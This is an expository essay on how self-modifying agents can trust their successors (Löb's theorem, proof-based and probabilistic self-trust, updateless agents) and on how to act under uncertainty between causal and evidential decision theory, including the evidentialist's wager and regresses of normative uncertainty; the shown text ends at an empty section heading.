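The simplest way around the problem is for each agent to build a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. Define T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from trusting a system weaker than its own, so a chain of four agents is possible, starting with one that uses T₃ and ending with one that uses T₀.

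| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | T₃ | T₂ |
| Bob | T₂ | T₁ |
| Cy | T₁ | T₀ |
| Dee | T₀ | Only something weaker than T₀ |

Ann reasons that Bob will take an action only if T₂ proves it is safe, and that whatever T₂ proves is true. Bob's actions, including building Cy, will therefore be safe, so Ann doesn't have to examine Cy separately.

The third rewrite produces Dee, who can't approve another agent that uses T₀, even if she is much faster than Ann and knows more about the world. Each successor is also unable to prove some theorems that its predecessor could. For example, Ann can prove that T₂ is consistent, but Bob can't.

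An agent that wanted to rewrite itself once a day for a year would have to start with 365 levels. Starting with infinitely many levels only postpones the problem. If Ann used a system that combined T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on without end, she could approve a successor at level one million or one billion, but she would have to pick some finite level, and each later successor would have a lower one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct an endless chain of agents. In both, each agent can prove that activating the next is justified, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start. *Paradoxes of rational agency* calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

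### The procrastination paradox

A puzzle that Yudkowsky described in 2013 shows why trust that never runs out can be dangerous. An agent has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. Each day, it presses the button unless it can prove that a later version of itself will.

Suppose the agent fully trusts its own proofs. On Monday, it reasons that on Tuesday it will either press the button or prove that a later version will. Because it takes whatever it proves to be true, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, and doesn't press it on Monday. It reasons the same way on every later day, so it never presses the button, and what it proved on Monday was false.

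The faulty step is "whatever it proves is true", which a consistent T cannot prove about itself. This limit on trust makes endless self-improvement difficult, but it also lets the agents in the chain of four avoid the paradox of endless delay. Ann, Bob and Cy can each leave the button to the next agent. Dee can't use this argument about a successor that shares her system, so if she has no other proof that someone will press the button, she presses it herself.

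### A machine-checked chain of updates

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) give a more practical construction in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*. They worked in HOL4, a computer program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Building on an earlier description of HOL inside HOL itself, they wrote a program that produces theorems of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem does not rule this out because they add an assumption that ordinary HOL proofs can't use, the existence of a "strongly inaccessible cardinal". This is an infinite size so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove that anything has it.

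Fallenstein and Kumar's main example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. One safe policy is to require every new version to keep the same replacement mechanism. They wanted to allow new mechanisms, as long as the update comes with a proof that it is safe.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The system installs v only if it receives a proof of

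for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's program can show that if such a proof exists, then

for every t, C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

The argument for the original version, v₀, then goes as follows:

1. Someone verifies that v₀ behaves safely until it is replaced.
2. Suppose C(t + 1) holds and v₀ installs a new version v. It must have received the required proof, so v is safe for t updates.
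3. Counting the change from v₀ to v, the original version is safe for t + 1 updates.

The conclusion, C(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀), has the same form as the statement that v₀ requires of its successors. Each update uses up one cardinal but leaves one fewer update to account for. Since the proofs hold for every t, no version has to choose a level from which to count down, and each can use the same argument to approve the next. Fallenstein and Kumar call this technique model polymorphism.

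To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, one has to accept C(t) for every t. The existence of a still larger cardinal, called a Mahlo cardinal, would guarantee this. Set theorists often assume one exists, but HOL can't prove it.

The method works for requirements that a system violates at a definite moment, such as a ban on overwriting a file. It fails for a requirement to press a button eventually, because a system can keep putting this off without there being any update at which it has broken the requirement. The designer could solve this by setting a deadline.

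Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principles but did not build a working self-modifying system. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), they ran into difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious, and they planned to build toy models of agents next.

### What the obstacle means for the Gödel machine

The Gödel machine has to prove only that switching to new code has higher expected utility than not switching, not that everything the new code does will be safe. Many rewrites therefore raise no problem. Suppose the machine can prove that its search will find a certain rewrite after 200 steps, and that the rewrite will earn an extra 1 unit of utility per step. If a patch takes 5 steps to install and cuts the search to 100 steps, the machine gets the rewrite 95 steps sooner and gains 95 units. It can prove this without any general trust in its own proofs.

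The difficulty arises when the patch is valuable because a faster search will find improvements that nobody has identified yet. One way to count that benefit is to prove that any rewrite the machine later proves useful will be useful, which is another case of □φ → φ. Unless its axioms give some other reason to expect those rewrites to help, the machine may reject a good improvement to its own search. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it concerns only the rewrites that the machine makes. Moser and colleagues proved that any sound checker must miss some improvements, and Löb's theorem implies that a proof-based machine is likely to miss an important group of them.

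Some newer designs would have the same limitation. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct a self-improving program that can simulate its own code. They prove that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine in the rewrites it makes, and so has the same guarantee of optimality. It would therefore also miss any rewrite that a Gödel machine misses.

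### Trust without certainty

An agent might avoid the obstacle by assigning probabilities instead of demanding proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, from the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a function P that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about P. They required that for any numbers a and b,

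if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent with these beliefs knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small. Christiano and colleagues proved that a function that assigns such probabilities exists.

An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would be inconsistent. For example, let G be a sentence that means "P(G) is less than 1", and suppose P(G) were 0.9. The agent would be certain that P(G) lies between 0.8 and 0.95, and therefore that P(G) is less than 1. But that is what G means, so P(G) would have to be 1, not 0.9. The same reasoning rules out every other value below 1, so P(G) is 1. The agent is certain that P(G) is greater than 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but not that P(G) equals 1. Step 1 in the proof of Löb's theorem fails for such an agent, because the agent can be certain of something without being certain that it is certain.

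This approach has two drawbacks. The agent is certain of G, which is false, so its trust in itself is slightly misplaced. And no computer could calculate P.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable, though far too slow for practical use. A logical inductor gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it has more time to think. The probabilities work like prices in a market, and the algorithm sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly,

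P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

For example, if it learned that it would later be more than 90% confident of a conjecture, it would immediately become at least about 90% confident.

A logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs, as one would want from an agent that expects to become wiser. But this guarantee holds only in the long run, and the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm. An agent that builds a different kind of successor would need a separate reason to trust the successor's beliefs, and also need to know that the successor will act well on them.

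### Updateless agents that trust themselves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) connects trust in a successor's reasoning with trust in its decisions. It defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. It also sketches proofs that agents using updateless decision theory can trust themselves in this sense.

Demski and colleagues' simplest result is close to the earlier argument that an agent choosing its whole policy by a fixed standard has no reason to rewrite itself. If payoffs depend only on outward behavior, the agent can behave as the rewritten version would, and get the same payoffs, without rewriting itself. For example, instead of modifying its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot can pretend to use the iron and then act as the modified robot would have acted. They find the result unsatisfying because an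 agent that has worked out its entire policy in advance has no need to trust anyone.

They therefore turn to an earlier version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.0, in which the agent works out its response to each situation separately. It still uses its original probabilities, but it can be unsure how it will respond in other situations, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a green or a red button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it is 80% confident that it will press red in the other round, whatever it does in this one, pressing green has an expected value of $2 and pressing red $4, so it presses red. If it could rewrite itself during the first round to press green in the second, it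 would do so, press green both times, and collect $10.

Demski and colleagues' main theorem excludes coordination failures like this one and considers rewrites that force a single response in some other situation. The argument has four steps:

1. Making the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it and then giving the forced response anyway.
2. This can't be worth more than the best available combination of an action now and a response in the other situation.
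3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the other response to its own decision rule.
4. It knows that it will follow this rule, so it has no reason to prefer the rewrite.

This fits the Vingean principle better, because the agent knows which rule it will use without knowing what it will choose. But the proof relies heavily on step 3, and the theorem assumes what that step needs instead of deriving it. The agent has to know how valuable its later choice will be, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They admit that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

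The theorem also requires the agent's probabilities to describe themselves, so a fuller version would need something like Christiano's framework. It doesn't cover a typical change of decision theory, which would alter the agent's responses in many situations at once. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this restriction but not remove it. An agent that learns from experience can't observe all the effects of a permanent change to itself within a finite time.

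Demski and colleagues hope to replace the idealized probabilities with a form of logical induction. The main difficulty is that an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, which are nearly arbitrary in a logical inductor. The agent should instead use what it has worked out since then, unless it has a good reason not to. They list conditions that they conjecture would make this possible, but they haven't proved a theorem for such agents.

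### Successors with a different decision theory

If a successor is only faster or better informed, it judges actions by the same standard as the original agent. The agent needs to know that when the successor proves an action is best, it is. If the successor has a new decision theory as well, the agent must also show that choosing the best action by the new theory serves the agent's purposes as judged by the old one.

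Better logic can't make an agent agree with its successor's choices. In the retro blackmail case, a causal agent would reject the patch even if it had a complete proof that the patched program reasons perfectly, because it would still disagree with the program's choices.

The agent also has to decide whether to judge the successor's actions one at a time or all together. Suppose an agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) expects a predictor to examine its code before it faces Newcomb's problem. Its best successor is then one that takes only one box. But if the agent required every later action to be the best one by CDT at the time, it would reject this successor for leaving $1,000 behind. It can approve the successor only by evaluating the successor's whole policy from the moment of the rewrite. So the rule "approve a successor only if each of its actions will be safe" is too strict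 for many changes of decision theory if "safe" means permissible by the old theory at the time of action.

Replacing a decision theory is easier in one respect than continual self-improvement. An agent that expects to switch only once can accept a successor whose proof system is one level weaker than its own, because it will give up that strength only once. If the new rule is simple enough, the agent may not need to trust the successor's proofs at all. For example, it can work out directly how a successor that always refuses blackmail will respond to a threat.

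## Choosing when no proof settles the matter

An agent considering replacing its whole decision theory will rarely have a proof that the new one is better. More often it has good arguments on both sides and has to act while, say, 80% confident that CDT is correct and 20% confident that EDT is.

### Three ways to act on divided confidence

The simplest policy is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be correct, a rule philosophers call My Favorite Theory. The agent in the example would act as if it were certain of CDT. It wouldn't have to compare one theory's values with another's, but the result would depend on how it counts theories. If it were 40% confident in CDT and 30% confident in each of two versions of EDT, it would follow CDT despite being 60% confident that some version of EDT is correct.

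My Favorite Theory also ignores what is at stake. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the open box is empty. CDT is then indifferent between taking only the closed box (one-boxing) and taking both (two-boxing), while EDT favors one-boxing by $980,000. Someone who is 90% confident in CDT loses nothing by one-boxing under either theory, yet the rule also permits two-boxing. A defender could use the less likely theory to break ties, but if the open box held a single cent, CDT would favor two-boxing and the rule would require it.

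A second policy is to keep the old theory until confidence in its rival passes a threshold, such as 95%, and then switch completely. A high threshold stops the agent from going back and forth whenever its opinion wavers, which makes sense if rewriting takes a lot of resources or is permanent. But a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the stakes either.

The third policy does. In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016), MacAskill proposes choosing the act with the highest "meta expected value":

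MEV(A) = Σ P(D) × V_D(A),

where the sum runs over decision theories D, P(D) is the agent's confidence that D is correct, and V_D(A) is the value D assigns to the act A. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the same approach to uncertainty about moral theories.

The idea goes back to Nozick. In a 1991 lecture, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, he proposed ranking acts by

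DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A),

where CEU and EEU are the causal and evidential expected utilities of A, and Wc and We are weights. Nozick first presented the weights as degrees of confidence. He then went further and treated them as the "legitimate force" of each principle, because he thought that neither was adequate alone. MacAskill objects in his thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), that this leaves the weights unexplained, whereas an agent already has degrees of confidence.

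Nozick admitted he had no theory of the weights and wondered whether they might vary between types of decision. *Accounting for Context* (2026) gives a reason for caution by proving that some ways of letting confidence in moral theories vary with context can stop an agent from preferring an act that all the theories prefer.

### The sums for Newcomb's problem

The following calculation is not taken from Nozick or MacAskill. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent's confidence in EDT is e, with the rest in CDT. EDT favors one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favors two-boxing by $1,000. If a dollar counts the same under both theories, the agent should take one box when

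e × $979,000 > (1 − e) × $1,000,

which means when e is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%. Even an agent that is 99.8% confident in CDT should therefore one-box.

If the open box contains X, EDT favors one-boxing by $980,000 − X and CDT favors two-boxing by X, so the threshold is X/$980,000.

| Open box | EDT's margin for one box | CDT's margin for two boxes | Confidence in EDT needed to one-box |
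|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $979,999 | $1 | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $98,000 | $882,000 | $98,000 | 10% |
| $490,000 | $490,000 | $490,000 | 50% |
| $900,000 | $80,000 | $900,000 | 92% |

This fits Nozick's observation that two-boxers become uncomfortable with their argument when the open box contains only $1, and one-boxers with theirs when it contains $900,000. He concluded that nobody has complete confidence in either argument.

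MacAskill sharpens the contrast with two cases. In the first, the open box contains a stick of gum, and the closed box contains enough medicine to save a million lives if the predictor expected one-boxing. He thinks taking both boxes would clearly be a mistake. In the second, the open box contains the means to save a million lives, and the closed box may contain the same again plus a stick of gum. Here he thinks leaving the open box behind would clearly be a mistake. CDT recommends two-boxing in both cases and EDT recommends one-boxing, but someone with a little confidence in each theory gets both of MacAskill's verdicts from the formula.

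MacAskill also considers a case with equal stakes, in which the open box contains $10, the closed box may contain $20 and the predictor is perfect. He used to think of himself as a "stark-raving one-boxer", but he feels almost no inclination to one-box here. The inclination returns only when the closed box might contain about twenty times as much as the open one, which corresponds to about 5% confidence in EDT under the formula.

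But people who one-box for high stakes may be following CDT while suspecting that their choice affects the contents. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) say that they would take both boxes if they knew their choice had no influence on the contents, but would have reason to take only the closed box if they couldn't rule out an influence. MacAskill replies that he would make the same judgments if ten thousand lives were at stake instead of the gum. That rules out very slight doubts as an explanation, but in the first case a 2% suspicion that the choice affects the contents would still be enough to explain the judgment.

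### Paying to learn which theory is correct

MacAskill and colleagues also use the value of information to argue for hedging. Suppose lives depend on your choice in a Newcomb problem, and for $5 you can buy a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. It seems reckless not to buy it. But one-boxing immediately is better than buying the book and then one-boxing according to EDT, and two-boxing immediately is better than buying it and then two-boxing according to CDT. Only a standard that accounts for your uncertainty about which theory is correct could recommend the book.

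Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, shows that the simple weighted average is not that standard. In his example, Rita is equally confident in expected utility theory and in Buchak's risk-weighted theory with R(p) = p². She can keep a sticker worth 32 or give it up for a coin toss that pays 96 or 0. An oracle offers to tell her for free which theory is correct, and she will then follow it.

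| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Simple average | Russell's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Toss the coin | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

The simple average ranks asking the oracle last. This happens because each theory also evaluates what Rita would do if that theory were false, when she would be following its rival. Russell's version uses each theory's evaluation only on the assumption that the theory is correct:

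Σ P(D is correct) × V_D(A, given that D is correct).

The oracle is then worth (48 + 32)/2 = 40, the highest value of the three. In the usual Newcomb problem, the payoffs don't depend on which theory is correct, so this change doesn't affect the 0.1% threshold. But the new version has a drawback. Russell proves that if risk aversion might be rational, an agent that always wants to know which theory is correct will sometimes prefer not to learn ordinary facts.

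### Whether the stakes can be compared

The 0.1% figure assumes that a dollar of evidential expected value counts as much as a dollar of causal expected value. Comparisons of this kind are notoriously difficult in ethics. For example, someone torn between a theory that counts lives saved and one that forbids certain ways of saving them has no obvious common unit for comparing the two.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the problem is much easier for CDT and EDT. The two theories differ only in which probabilities they use, so the agent can apply a single utility function to both.

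This answer is convincing for CDT and EDT, but it doesn't extend to every rival. In the earlier choice between medicines, Maximin favors Medicine 1 by 3 to 0 and expected utility theory favors Medicine 2 by 6 to 5.4. Under the formula, an agent should take Medicine 1 if its confidence in Maximin exceeds one-sixth. But Maximin only ranks options, and squaring its numbers keeps the same ranking while raising the margin to 9, which lowers the threshold to one-sixteenth.

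For theories that only rank options, MacAskill recommends a voting method called the Borda rule. It gives an option points for each alternative it beats under a theory, weighted by the agent's confidence in that theory. With only two options, the rule picks the one favored by the more probable theory, so the stakes again make no difference.

Russell proves that an agent which always wants even partial information about which theory is correct must choose as if it were adding up one utility function for each theory. Each function only has to match its theory's ranking, so the theories don't need to share a unit from the start. But the agent still has to decide how large a gain under one theory makes up for a given loss under another, which the proof doesn't determine.

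### The evidentialist's wager

If the stakes under CDT and EDT are comparable, they may be very unequal for an agent that cares about others. This is the basis of the evidentialist's wager, which has three premises:

- Experts disagree, so nobody should be nearly certain that CDT is correct.
- The universe probably contains many agents who reason similarly and face similar problems, which raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.
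- An uncertain agent should hedge, giving more weight to a theory when more is at stake under it.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the wager with a Newcomb problem in which the open box contains one dose of a life-saving cure and the closed box contains ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing saves 9.9 − 1.1 = 8.8 more lives in expectation under EDT, while two-boxing saves one more under CDT. An agent with only 1% confidence in EDT should take both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1.

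Suppose that N other agents face the same problem, and that the agent's decision to one-box raises by c the probability that each of them will one-box too. Under EDT, the stakes become 8.8 × (1 + cN) lives, because one-boxing is also evidence that the others will save more people. Under CDT, they remain at one life, because the agent doesn't influence the others. If the agent has 1% confidence in EDT, the stakes under EDT have to grow by a factor of 11.25 to justify one-boxing, and 1,025 other agents are enough for that if c is 1%. For comparison, MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ human lives in the future.

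The argument works only for altruists, because an agent that wants money for itself gains nothing when distant strangers find full boxes. The same reasoning supports functional decision theory over CDT, because functional decision theory also takes account of similar agents whom the agent cannot influence.

An agent could resist the wager by questioning the correlations. Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what this agent does, and enough of them would cancel out those who tend to do the same. MacAskill and colleagues respond that an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If the opposites were in the majority, EDT itself would recommend two-boxing, and the stakes would still be larger under EDT. This reply is reasonable, but how many agents face such problems and how closely their choices are linked remain open empirical questions.

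Another objection is that using the same utilities for both theories biases the comparison toward EDT. MacAskill and colleagues answer with an example in which it doesn't. The open box contains $10,000 for charity, and the closed box may contain $20,000. The agent's evil twin faces the same problem with amounts half as large, always makes the same choice as the agent, and gives his money to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as the charity does good. CDT still favors two-boxing by $10,000, but the twin reduces EDT's margin for one-boxing from $9,600 to $4,800.

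The premise about hedging is also open to dispute, because an agent could be uncertain whether to hedge and would then need a further theory to handle that uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a major challenge and defend only the conditional conclusion that if agents should hedge, altruistic ones should generally act as EDT recommends.

### When one theory's stakes decide everything

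Large stakes can make an agent's confidence almost irrelevant. If 10¹⁶ people faced the problem with the cure and c were 1%, the stakes under EDT would be about 9 × 10¹⁴ lives. An agent should then one-box even if it gave EDT only about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being correct.

In an infinite universe, any confidence in EDT above zero may be enough to favor following it. MacAskill and colleagues consider a method that compares acts by their expected value within a region around the agent and then lets the region grow. As it grows, the stakes under EDT increase without limit, while those under CDT stay the same. An awkward consequence of the method is that moving the same people to different places can change which of two worlds it ranks higher, even if nobody's welfare changes.

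Philosophers call it "fanaticism" when an arbitrarily small chance of infinite value can outweigh every finite good. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which develops a way to assign numbers to infinite sums, accepts that its approach is fanatical. But it notes that very large finite values cause similar trouble, so treating infinity differently may not solve the problem.

An agent could ignore theories below some minimum level of confidence, although any cutoff would be arbitrary. It could also rescale the theories so that the same amount is always at stake under each, but with two options, the agent again sides with the more probable theory. A defender of weighting can reply that expected utility theory has the same difficulty with ordinary uncertainty, since a stranger's promise of a large enough reward could outweigh everything else. That is true, but it shows only that the difficulty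 is widespread. An agent that already distrusts tiny chances of huge payoffs has the same reason to distrust the wager when its confidence in EDT is tiny. The objection is much weaker when the agent has 1% confidence in EDT and there are a few thousand similar agents.

### Hedging compared with switching

An agent that weights theories keeps all of them, so it can return to an earlier choice. Suppose the open box contains $98,000 and the agent is 20% confident in EDT. That is above the 10% threshold, so it takes only the closed box. If a new argument later lowers its confidence to 5%, it goes back to taking both.

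An agent that had rewritten itself to follow EDT would keep one-boxing. A hedging agent with 5% confidence in EDT would count each such choice as a loss of (0.95 × $98,000) − (0.05 × $882,000) = $49,000. The rewritten agent might come across the same new argument, but it would use EDT to evaluate any proposal to change back, and it may no longer have a copy of its old rule.

Deciding to switch theories also differs from making any single choice between boxes. Nozick imagines pills that turn people into consistent followers of one principle. CDT recommends the evidential pill if many Newcomb problems lie ahead, while EDT recommends the causal pill if there will be many problems like the smoking lesion. An agent considering a rewrite should therefore apply the weighting formula to the rewrite and all its later effects. For predictions that nobody has made yet, CDT already favors a one-boxing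 successor, so the agent needs no confidence in EDT to make that change.

Hedging also has a disadvantage when others act on predictions of the agent's behavior. No weighting of CDT and EDT would lead Parfit's hitchhiker to pay once it had reached the city, so the driver leaves it in the desert. Adding about 0.1% confidence in a policy-selecting theory, which favors paying by $979,010, is enough to make the hitchhiker pay, provided that the theories share a scale. But the driver has to predict that its confidence will still be that high when it arrives. A permanent rewrite of its decision theory would give her better grounds to trust it, because the hitchhiker could not change its mind on the way.

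## Stopping the regress of judging theories by theories

An agent that hedges between decision theories needs a rule for hedging. It can be unsure about that rule, and also about any further rule it might use to settle the matter. Three problems of this kind are easy to confuse.

### Justification, uncertainty and cost

In the regress of justification, each theory needs support from another. For example, an agent that uses a third theory to choose between expected utility theory and Maximin then has to justify the third theory, and so on without end.

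The regress of uncertainty starts when an agent is unsure which decision theory is correct. The agent described earlier is 40% confident in CDT and 30% confident in each of two versions of EDT. Under the rule My Favorite Theory, it should follow CDT and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Under a rival rule, My Favorite Option, it should choose the act that is most likely to be right, which is taking one box, at 60%. If the agent doesn't know which rule is correct, it needs another rule to choose between them, and it may be unsure about that one too.

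One regress arises because thinking takes time and effort. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could pick an amount immediately, or first choose a method, such as a detailed forecast or a rule of thumb. But choosing a method takes effort too, so they could first consider how to choose one, and so on.

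An agent can face one of these problems without the others. An agent that is certain of expected utility theory has no regress of uncertainty, but a critic can still ask it to justify the theory, and it still has to decide how long to think. If an agent's computations are instant and use no resources, it has no regress about how long to think, but it may still doubt its theory.

Not every regress is harmful. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that intelligent action can't always require intelligent planning beforehand, because that planning would require intelligent planning of its own, without end. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite series is not absurd in itself. Game theorists routinely assume that all the players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever. For decisions, Mongin cares about whether every level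 beyond some point gives the same answer.

### Accepting a theory that approves itself

Expected utility theory passes Pettigrew's test, so an agent that uses it could stop the regress there. The obvious objection is that this is circular, because the agent is using the theory to judge that same theory.

Philosophers have long debated a similar circularity in the defense of induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Arguing that induction will work because it has worked well so far is itself an induction. Someone who expects past patterns to reverse can defend their rule in the same way. Their predictions have nearly always failed, so by their own rule they should expect success from now on. Each rule supports itself, so this kind of support can't show which one to trust. The same problem applies to decision theories, since Maximin can pass Pettigrew's test too.

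Testing a theory by its own standards is circular but still informative, because the theory can fail. Induction would have failed if it had a poor record, and risk-weighted theory does fail for many agents. The test is also more useful to an agent that already relies on the theory than to someone deciding whether to trust it. An agent that already relies on the theory has to use some rule to check its rules, and the check can at least reveal a conflict. *Metanormative Regress* (Tarsney 2024) cites the philosopher Adam Elga's view that certain rules for forming beliefs "must be dogmatic with respect to their own correctness".

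Self-approval therefore gives an agent a reason, by its present standard, not to switch. It doesn't answer a critic who doubts that standard, and it doesn't help an agent that is already torn between two self-approving theories to choose between them.

### A standard that binds whatever the agent believes

On another proposal, a correct principle does not need the agent's approval. Tarsney calls a norm internal if it applies only to agents who have enough confidence in it, or at least in its verdict about their situation, and external if it applies to everyone, whatever they believe about it.

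Tarsney argues that at least one norm must be external. Suppose all norms were internal, and an agent had some confidence in conflicting norms at every level. To account for its uncertainty at one level, it would have to appeal to norms at the next level, where it would be uncertain again. It could never make a rational decision, which Tarsney finds unacceptable.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson puts the external norms at the bottom level. On his view, people ought to follow the correct moral theory even if they have no way to identify it. In Tarsney's illustration of this view, if eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for you than any other diet, you ought to eat it, even if you have compelling arguments that it is almost certainly seriously wrong. Applied to decision theory, the view implies that if CDT is correct, an agent should take both of Newcomb's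 boxes even if good arguments have made it 99% confident in EDT.

On Weatherson's view, an agent should follow the correct decision theory whatever its doubts about theories, so the regress of uncertainty never starts. But "follow the correct theory" doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which theory is correct. Weatherson's supporters can reply that a standard may be correct even when people can't tell whether they meet it. This reply is plausible if a decision theory is a criterion of rational action, but not if it is meant to be a procedure for deciding what to do.

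Tarsney prefers to make just one second-level norm external: the enkratic principle, roughly that a rational agent acts on its own judgment about what it ought to do. The agent's doubts about CDT and EDT then still matter, but not its doubts about the enkratic principle. Tarsney accepts the awkward consequence that the principle binds even an agent who has good reasons to reject it.

Tarsney and Weatherson disagree about whether an agent can be rational at one level and mistaken at another. On Tarsney's view, an agent can act rationally on a reasonable but false opinion about which decision theory is correct. Weatherson's view has no second level at which such an agent could count as rational.

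The philosopher Andrew Sepielli goes further than Tarsney and distinguishes many orders of rationality. An act can be rational given the agent's beliefs about which acts are best, but irrational given its beliefs about how to handle uncertainty. For example, the agent at the start of this section might follow My Favorite Theory and take both boxes, despite being confident that My Favorite Option is the better rule. Sepielli hoped that each step to a higher order would rule out at least one more act until the agent knew what to do, but he did not prove this.

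Thorstad argues that we should separately judge an action, the reasoning behind it and the choice of how to reason. In the well-known puzzle he uses as an example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so it can be rational to rely on a quick method. Here, though, both the method and the answer are wrong. A theory that counts an answer as rational whenever it results from a rational choice of method implies that neither mistake is irrational.

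### Verdicts that converge

An agent can be uncertain at every level and still reach a definite answer, if the answers get closer together at higher levels. Suppose it can toss a fair coin to win either 8 or nothing. It is 75% confident in expected utility theory, under which the toss is worth 4. It is 25% confident in a cautious theory under which the toss is worth 2, the midpoint between the average and the worst case.

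At the second level, the agent treats 4 and 2 as possible values of the toss, with probabilities of 75% and 25%, and applies both theories again. Expected utility theory gives (0.75 × 4) + (0.25 × 2) = 3.5. The cautious theory takes the midpoint between this average and the lower value, which is 2.75. The agent can repeat the process with 3.5 and 2.75, and so on.

| Level | Value by expected utility theory | Value by the cautious theory |
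|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 3.31 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Limit | 3.20 | 3.20 |

The gap shrinks to three-eighths of its previous size at each step, so both values approach 3.2. An agent that was certain of the weighting formula would have stopped at 3.5.

If the alternative to the toss is a sure payment of 3, the theories rank the options differently at levels 1 and 2, but both rank the toss higher from level 3 on. If the sure payment is exactly 3.2, the theories rank the options differently at every finite level, because one always values the toss slightly above 3.2 and the other slightly below. The agent can still work out the limit and see that the options are tied. But Sepielli's hope fails in this case, since no finite level rules out either option.

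The values are certain to converge for every act if the following conditions hold:

- The agent gives positive probability to only a finite number of theories, and uses the same theories with the same probabilities at every level.
- Each theory gives every act a value in every situation, on a shared scale.
- Small changes in the values from one level cause only small changes at the next.
- If the agent is unsure of an act's value at one level, every theory at the next level gives it a value strictly between the lowest and highest possibilities.

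By the last condition, the lowest value rises and the highest falls at each step. If they approached two different limits, applying the theories once more at those limits would bring the values closer together. Because small changes have only small effects, a step from values close enough to the limits would move at least one of them past its limit. This is impossible because the lowest value never rises above its limit and the highest never falls below its own, so the two limits must be the same.

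The result still holds if the theories differ from level to level or their values jump, but the agent may then have to continue past all the finite levels (1, 2, 3 and so on). The next level takes all their results into account, further levels follow, and eventually the gap closes.

The shared scale is essential. In an example from MacAskill's thesis, an agent rescales its values after each level, and the ranking of the two options keeps reversing forever.

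The last condition excludes Maximin, which always returns the lowest value. Without that condition, even a little confidence in Maximin can determine what the agent chooses. Suppose an agent is 99% confident in expected utility theory and 1% confident in Maximin at every level. It can have a penny for sure or a 99% chance of £100. Expected utility theory values the gamble at £99 on the first level and £98.01 on the second, because the agent is 1% confident in Maximin, which values the gamble at nothing. The value keeps falling by 1% per level and is less than a penny by level 917, so in the limit the agent prefers the penny.

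If the agent also gives 1% credence to a theory that ranks options by their best outcome, the values never converge, because at every level one theory values the gamble at £0 and another at £100.

The method also doesn't stop the regress of justification, because a critic can ask why every theory should give an intermediate value. And it assumes that the agent's choice has no bearing on which state is actual, so it doesn't directly cover Newcomb's problem. An agent undecided between CDT and EDT would have to start from the values each theory assigns and hope that the higher levels meet the conditions.

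### When more thought isn't worth the cost

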